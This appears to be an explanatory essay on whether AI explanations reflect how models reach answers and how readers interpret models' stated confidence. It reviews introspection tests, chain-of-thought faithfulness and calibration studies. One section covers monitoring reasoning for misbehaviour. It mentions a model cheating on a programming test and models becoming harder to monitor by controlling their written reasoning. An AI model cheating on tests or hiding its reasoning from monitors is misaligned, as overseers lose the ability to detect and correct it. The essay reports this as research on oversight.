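Singh and colleagues also re-examined tests in which a model predicts something about its own activations. In one, the model had to classify how strongly its remembered facts competed with a false statement in the prompt, using three categories. Gemma 3 27B had been right 48% of the time on one version of the task. A simple classifier got 57% right using only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", as represented before the model's first layer, so the model could have done as well from the words alone.

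Another version of the injection test avoids the problem of models saying yes too readily. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, disturbed the activations for one of them, and asked which it was. The base model chose correctly 89.6% of the time when they disturbed its first layer and 37.7% when they disturbed a slightly later one, compared with 11.1% by chance.

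The 89.6% is less impressive because the location is very easy to read from the activations. A linear probe found the right sentence 99.1% of the time, and even in an untrained network with random weights, a probe was right 37.2% of the time. Early in training, the probe was already at 98.3% while the model was still at chance, so the model took much longer to learn to report the location than to carry the information. Rubin and colleagues point out that the model may not use the same information as the probe, but a task that leaves such an obvious trace is still a weak test of whether a model can follow its own reasoning.

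A strong injected pattern is also quite different from the ordinary computation behind an answer. A model can detect one without tracking several routes to a sum or working out whether it would have chosen differently without the professor's opinion. Lindsey acknowledges that models may embellish the details in their reports, and that the experiment supports only the detection and the name of the concept. It doesn't support the explanation a chatbot gives when a user asks why it gave an answer.

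### When written reasoning is informative

In the hint experiments, a hint could change a model's answer without the model having to write anything about it, but some problems are too long to solve without written steps. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so to multiply two long numbers it will usually have to write down intermediate results and read them back. Those steps are then part of how it reaches the answer, and an error in one will probably make the answer wrong. Even for 36 + 59, a description of carrying could be accurate if Claude wrote out the steps before the answer and used them.

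Researchers can alter a model's written reasoning to test whether it matches how the model reached its answer. Young describes work by Lanham and colleagues, who cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it and checked whether the answer changed. How much the answer depended on the reasoning varied a lot between tasks. A model's overall faithfulness rate is therefore not very informative, and rates measured with hints in multiple-choice questions may not predict faithfulness well in long calculations or programming.

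Written reasoning can also be useful even when it is incomplete. In *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, OpenAI found that checking a model's reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than checking only its actions and final answers. A model planning to cheat on a programming test may write the plan down because it needs the plan to carry out the work. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend using this monitoring alongside other safety methods, since it will miss some misbehaviour and changes in training could weaken it.

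Even on hard problems, where a model may have to write down its calculations, it doesn't have to write down why it chose one approach over another. For example, if the prompt includes a professor's opinion, that opinion could make the model stop checking as soon as it reaches the professor's answer. The model would have used every step it wrote down, but those steps might not show why it stopped.

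The reply also depends on hard problems continuing to need written steps. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that pre-release tests indicate a weakening in several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured how well models solve problems without writing any reasoning, and how well they can control what their written reasoning contains. It treated both as rough indications of how hard a model would be to monitor.

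Solving problems without written reasoning improved as base models got better at predicting text. The measure of this is *perplexity*, which for a text of $T$ tokens is

$$\left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})\right)^{-1/T}$$

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gave every token a probability of 50% would have a perplexity of 2, and one that gave every token 80% would have 1.25. Some changes to the network's design helped models do without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could make models better at controlling what their reasoning contained.

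The researchers conclude that as models become more capable, they will become harder to monitor through their reasoning. The link with perplexity is the more troubling result, because pretraining aims to lower perplexity. Developers could avoid training that teaches a model to control its reasoning, but they are unlikely to give up better base models. As those models improve, they will handle more problems the way Claude handles 36 + 59, reaching the answer straight away and composing an explanation afterwards.

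## How people read a model's confidence

An explanation can change how much a reader believes a model's answer, even if it doesn't show how the model reached that answer. Under NIST's meaningful principle, the audience should understand an explanation. For a statement of confidence, this should mean that readers end up about as sure as the model is. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured the gap between readers' confidence and the model's. Their university, UC Irvine (2025), announced the study's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence* the following January.

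### The gap between models and readers

The researchers recruited 301 people in the United States. Each person read a model's answers to 40 questions, with explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o-mini answered trivia. The participants never saw the models' confidence, which the researchers took from token probabilities (using P(True) for the trivia).

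In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations. In the second, 179 people read versions of three lengths that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The researchers assigned these openings regardless of the model's confidence, then kept only the estimates for which the two happened to match. For GPT-3.5, "not sure" matched a confidence of up to 65% and "sure" a confidence above 75%.

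| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error: model | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Readers, ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Readers, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| AUROC: model | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| Readers, ordinary explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| Readers, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

Readers given ordinary explanations overestimated the models' accuracy and were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' token probabilities distinguished them much better, so the explanations left out useful information that was available in the models.

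The choice of questions may account for some of the overestimation. To cover every level of confidence, Steyvers and colleagues included an unusually large share of doubtful answers. GPT-4o-mini got 85% right in a sample of 5,000 trivia questions but only 63% of those in the experiment. A reader who assumed its usual accuracy would have had a calibration error of about 0.22, worse than the participants' 0.165. The choice of questions can't explain the results for the other two models, because their accuracy in the experiment was within 8 percentage points of their usual accuracy.

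Longer explanations made readers more confident without making them better at judging whether answers were correct. The long versions typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, while the shortest gave only the answer and the model's confidence, in about nine words. Readers' AUROC was 0.54 with the long versions and 0.57 with the shortest. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may encourage longer explanations, because people prefer them.

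### What matched wording can and can't do

Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved both calibration and discrimination. The researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data, which overstates the improvement. For GPT-3.5, the AUROC averaged 0.649 and the calibration error 0.203 across all the cut-offs they tried, so a little over half of the improvement remained without picking the best ones. In a third experiment, with 81 more people, the researchers rewrote the ordinary explanations to express doubt and got similar results.

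But nobody in these experiments used a chatbot whose wording reliably matched its confidence. Participants saw "I am not sure" as often on strong answers as on weak ones. People might rely on the wording more if they learned from experience that it was informative.

Asking a model to explain its doubt can also produce bad reasons. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that two carts have the same velocity after they collide and stick together. When told to explain briefly why it was not sure, it wrote that their velocities might differ and then endorsed another option. It could have expressed the doubt without inventing a reason by writing "I am not sure that the answer is A".

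Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves after seeing the model's answer, and matched wording did not make them more accurate. When they rejected the model's answer, their own was right 33% of the time and the model's was right 39% of the time. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know a better one, so a warning is more useful to someone who can look the answer up.

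### "I'm not sure, but"

In an earlier experiment, *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source. Most participants also saw replies from a fictional AI search engine, adapted from real replies by Microsoft's Copilot. Half of its answers were right. Two groups saw hedges on half the replies, chosen at random, so hedging was unrelated to whether an answer was right.

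| | No hedges | "I'm not sure, but…" | "It's not clear, but…" | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Right overall | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Right when the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |
| Willingness to use the AI (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

First-person hedges made people agree with the AI less and raised their accuracy by about nine points. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects on both, which could have been due to chance. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system, although they rated its trustworthiness about the same. A developer who judged hedges only by whether users liked them might therefore choose the less effective kind.

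Random hedges could raise people's accuracy because the AI was wrong so often that almost any extra suspicion helped. People without the AI did best. They searched the internet for 93% of their answers, compared with 19% for people who saw unhedged replies.

People's reports didn't match their behaviour, as in the trust study by Papenmeier and colleagues. Participants with the AI said they had used its linked sources for 64% to 72% of their answers, but they clicked a link for only 31% to 35%.

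### Training on the reader's forecast

Rewards for numerical confidence score the number a model writes. Band, Li and colleagues at Stanford instead score what a reader concludes from the text, in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024). Their model writes a paragraph $z$ on a topic. A reader then uses only that paragraph to forecast the answer to a related question $x$, giving each possible answer a probability. If the true answer is $y$, the reward is

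$$R = \ln f(x,z)_y$$

where $f(x,z)_y$ is the probability the reader gave to the true answer. One test asked what Hiram Percy Maxim invented for guns, and the answer was the silencer. The trained model's paragraph gave a 50% chance to the Maxim gun, 25% to the silencer and 25% to the machine gun. A reader who adopted those figures would earn it $\ln 0.25$, or about −1.4. A comparison model wrote flatly that Maxim had invented the Maxim machine gun. That leaves no probability for the silencer, and the reward would be about −9.2, the lowest allowed.

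The reward is the logarithmic score of the reader's forecast. This is a proper scoring rule, so the average reward is highest when the forecast matches the true probabilities. If two possible answers have probabilities of 60% and 40%, a paragraph that conveys those figures gets an average reward of −0.67, while one that conveys 99% and 1% gets −1.85. The reward depends on the probability given to the *true* answer, so the model can't gain by deliberately giving a wrong answer with no confidence, as it could under the logarithmic penalty that Damani and colleagues tested.

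Human readers would be too slow and expensive for training, so Band and colleagues replaced them with two smaller models. One lists the possible answers in the paragraph, and the other gives each a probability. Training includes a penalty if the probabilities don't add up to 1, because otherwise the writing model could increase its reward by making every answer look certain.

Before this stage, they taught Llama 2 7B to express confidence. They sampled eight paragraphs on each topic, had Claude 2 combine them into one that stated how often each claim appeared, and trained Llama on the combined paragraphs.

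People then read paragraphs on 1,008 trivia questions. Their forecasts had a calibration error of 0.404 with a model trained only to be accurate, 0.163 after the first stage of confidence training and 0.116 after the second. The first and last of these models were both about 60% accurate. Much of the improvement follows from the instructions, which told readers to take the text literally and ignore what they already knew. Readers therefore treated unhedged statements as certain, so the error of 0.404 is the share of answers that were wrong. Ordinary readers would probably have had some doubts.

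### Training on whether the listener accepts an answer

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, use a simpler judgement by the reader, whether to accept an answer. A speaker model writes ten replies to each trivia question. A listener model reads each reply with the answer itself blanked out, so that it has to judge mainly by how sure the reply sounds, and estimates the probability that it would accept the answer. Estimates above the median count as acceptance. Training then compares pairs of replies to the same question and favours the better one, in this order:

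- a right answer that the listener accepts, or a wrong one that it rejects
- a right answer that it rejects
- a wrong answer that it accepts

This method covers tone and detail as well as explicit hedges. The trained model hedged more when it was wrong and gave more detail when it was right. Asked when the attack on Pearl Harbor happened, it gave the rationale "Pearl Harbor. Duh." and correctly answered December with 100% confidence.

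In a test with people, the number of wrong answers they accepted fell from 32 to 17, while the number of right answers they accepted barely changed (31 and 30). The test had only five participants and just under 80 replies per model. Some of the drop may come from abstention, because readers can't accept an answer when the model doesn't give one. In a larger automated test, abstention rose from under 1% to 25%.

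Training a model to express confidence through detail and tone has a risk that training it to state numbers does not. Steyvers and colleagues found that readers trust longer explanations more, whether or not that trust is warranted. A model that has learned to sound authoritative when it is right will be especially persuasive on subjects where it is wrongly confident.

### What "likely" means

For one of their automated tests, Band and colleagues converted phrases into probabilities using consensus values from a 1990 study: 30% for "possible", 65% for "good chance", 75% for "likely" and 95% for "almost certain". Consensus values hide differences between readers. If one person takes "likely" to mean 60% and another takes it to mean 85%, the word cannot be calibrated for both. If both should act only above 75%, the same sentence leads them to opposite decisions.

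Steyvers and colleagues found that participants agreed only moderately with each other, even on "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure". They averaged each participant's estimates for every combination of wording and length, and found that the average correlation between two people was about 0.55 on the exam questions and 0.34 on trivia.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer in a simulated trivia task, depending on how it was phrased.

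| Opening of the answer | Relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 responses for each phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be only four people. The extremes are clear, though. "I'm not sure" was the most common hedge the study collected from chat models, and people in this task treated it almost as a refusal to answer. In the medical experiment, people still gave the same answer as the AI about 73% of the time when its reply began with "I'm not sure, but". There the hedge introduced a full reply with sources, and many people would have chosen the same answer anyway. The effect of a phrase depends on its setting, so a fixed dictionary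 of phrases can't fully solve the problem.

Percentages avoid the ambiguity of a word like "likely", but they can still be unclear or misread. Kim, Liao and colleagues cite research showing that even experts often misread numerical uncertainty and that people tend to prefer words. It may also be unclear what a number covers. In one biography, Band and colleagues' model gave 75% confidence that an engineer had been chief designer for teams "like Ferrari and McLaren", which could mean either team or both. Writing "likely (about 75%)" would at least give readers a familiar word and its intended meaning.

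The placement of a warning also affects how people respond to it. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, a user study from May 2026, compared marking uncertainty on individual tokens, on relations within an answer, and on the answer as a whole. Marks on tokens made people agree with the AI more but did not make them better at finding errors. Perhaps the unmarked words looked as if someone had checked them. Marks on relations led people to click fewer links and search the web less, so a detailed display of uncertainty can reduce the checking it should encourage.

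### Hedging everything

If a model hedges every answer, or always writes "65%", readers can't tell from its confidence which answers to check. Hedging every answer can also make readers reject good ones. In the medical experiment, an impersonal hedge lowered people's accuracy from 94.8% to 83.1% when the AI was right and raised it from 32.8% to 48.0% when the AI was wrong. On those figures, hedging at random improves overall accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 57% of the time. Claude Fable 5.2 was above that threshold even on the difficult questions in AA-Omniscience, where it got 79% right.

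Suppose an AI gets 80 questions out of 100 right and readers respond to hedges as they did in that experiment.

| Answers with a hedge | Questions readers get right |
|---|---|
| None | 82.4 |
| All 100 | 76.1 |
| 15 of the 20 wrong ones and 15 of the 80 right ones | 82.9 |
| Only the 20 wrong ones | 85.4 |

Hedging every answer is the worst policy in this table. Even hedging based on a fairly good signal, which catches three-quarters of the errors, is barely better than never hedging, because the signal also flags 15 correct answers. First-person hedges would do somewhat better, since they do less harm when the AI is right. The estimates behind the table are imprecise.

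The table also depends on the assumption that people keep responding to hedges. Someone who sees the same caveat on every answer, and finds most of the answers right, has good reason to start ignoring it and probably will. The medical experiment couldn't test this because participants answered eight questions in one session. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) studies risk warnings on health answers by randomly assigning people to one of five conditions. It measures their trust and their confidence in deciding when to rely on a model, not whether they still notice a warning after months of use.

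Participants' comments in the medical experiment suggest one way hedges could lose their effect. Of the 186 people who saw hedges, 102 thought the system had trouble answering that particular question, which is a good reason to check the answer. But a few thought the system was avoiding legal responsibility or was not allowed to give medical advice without a caveat. A reader who believes that has no reason to check a hedged answer more carefully than any other.
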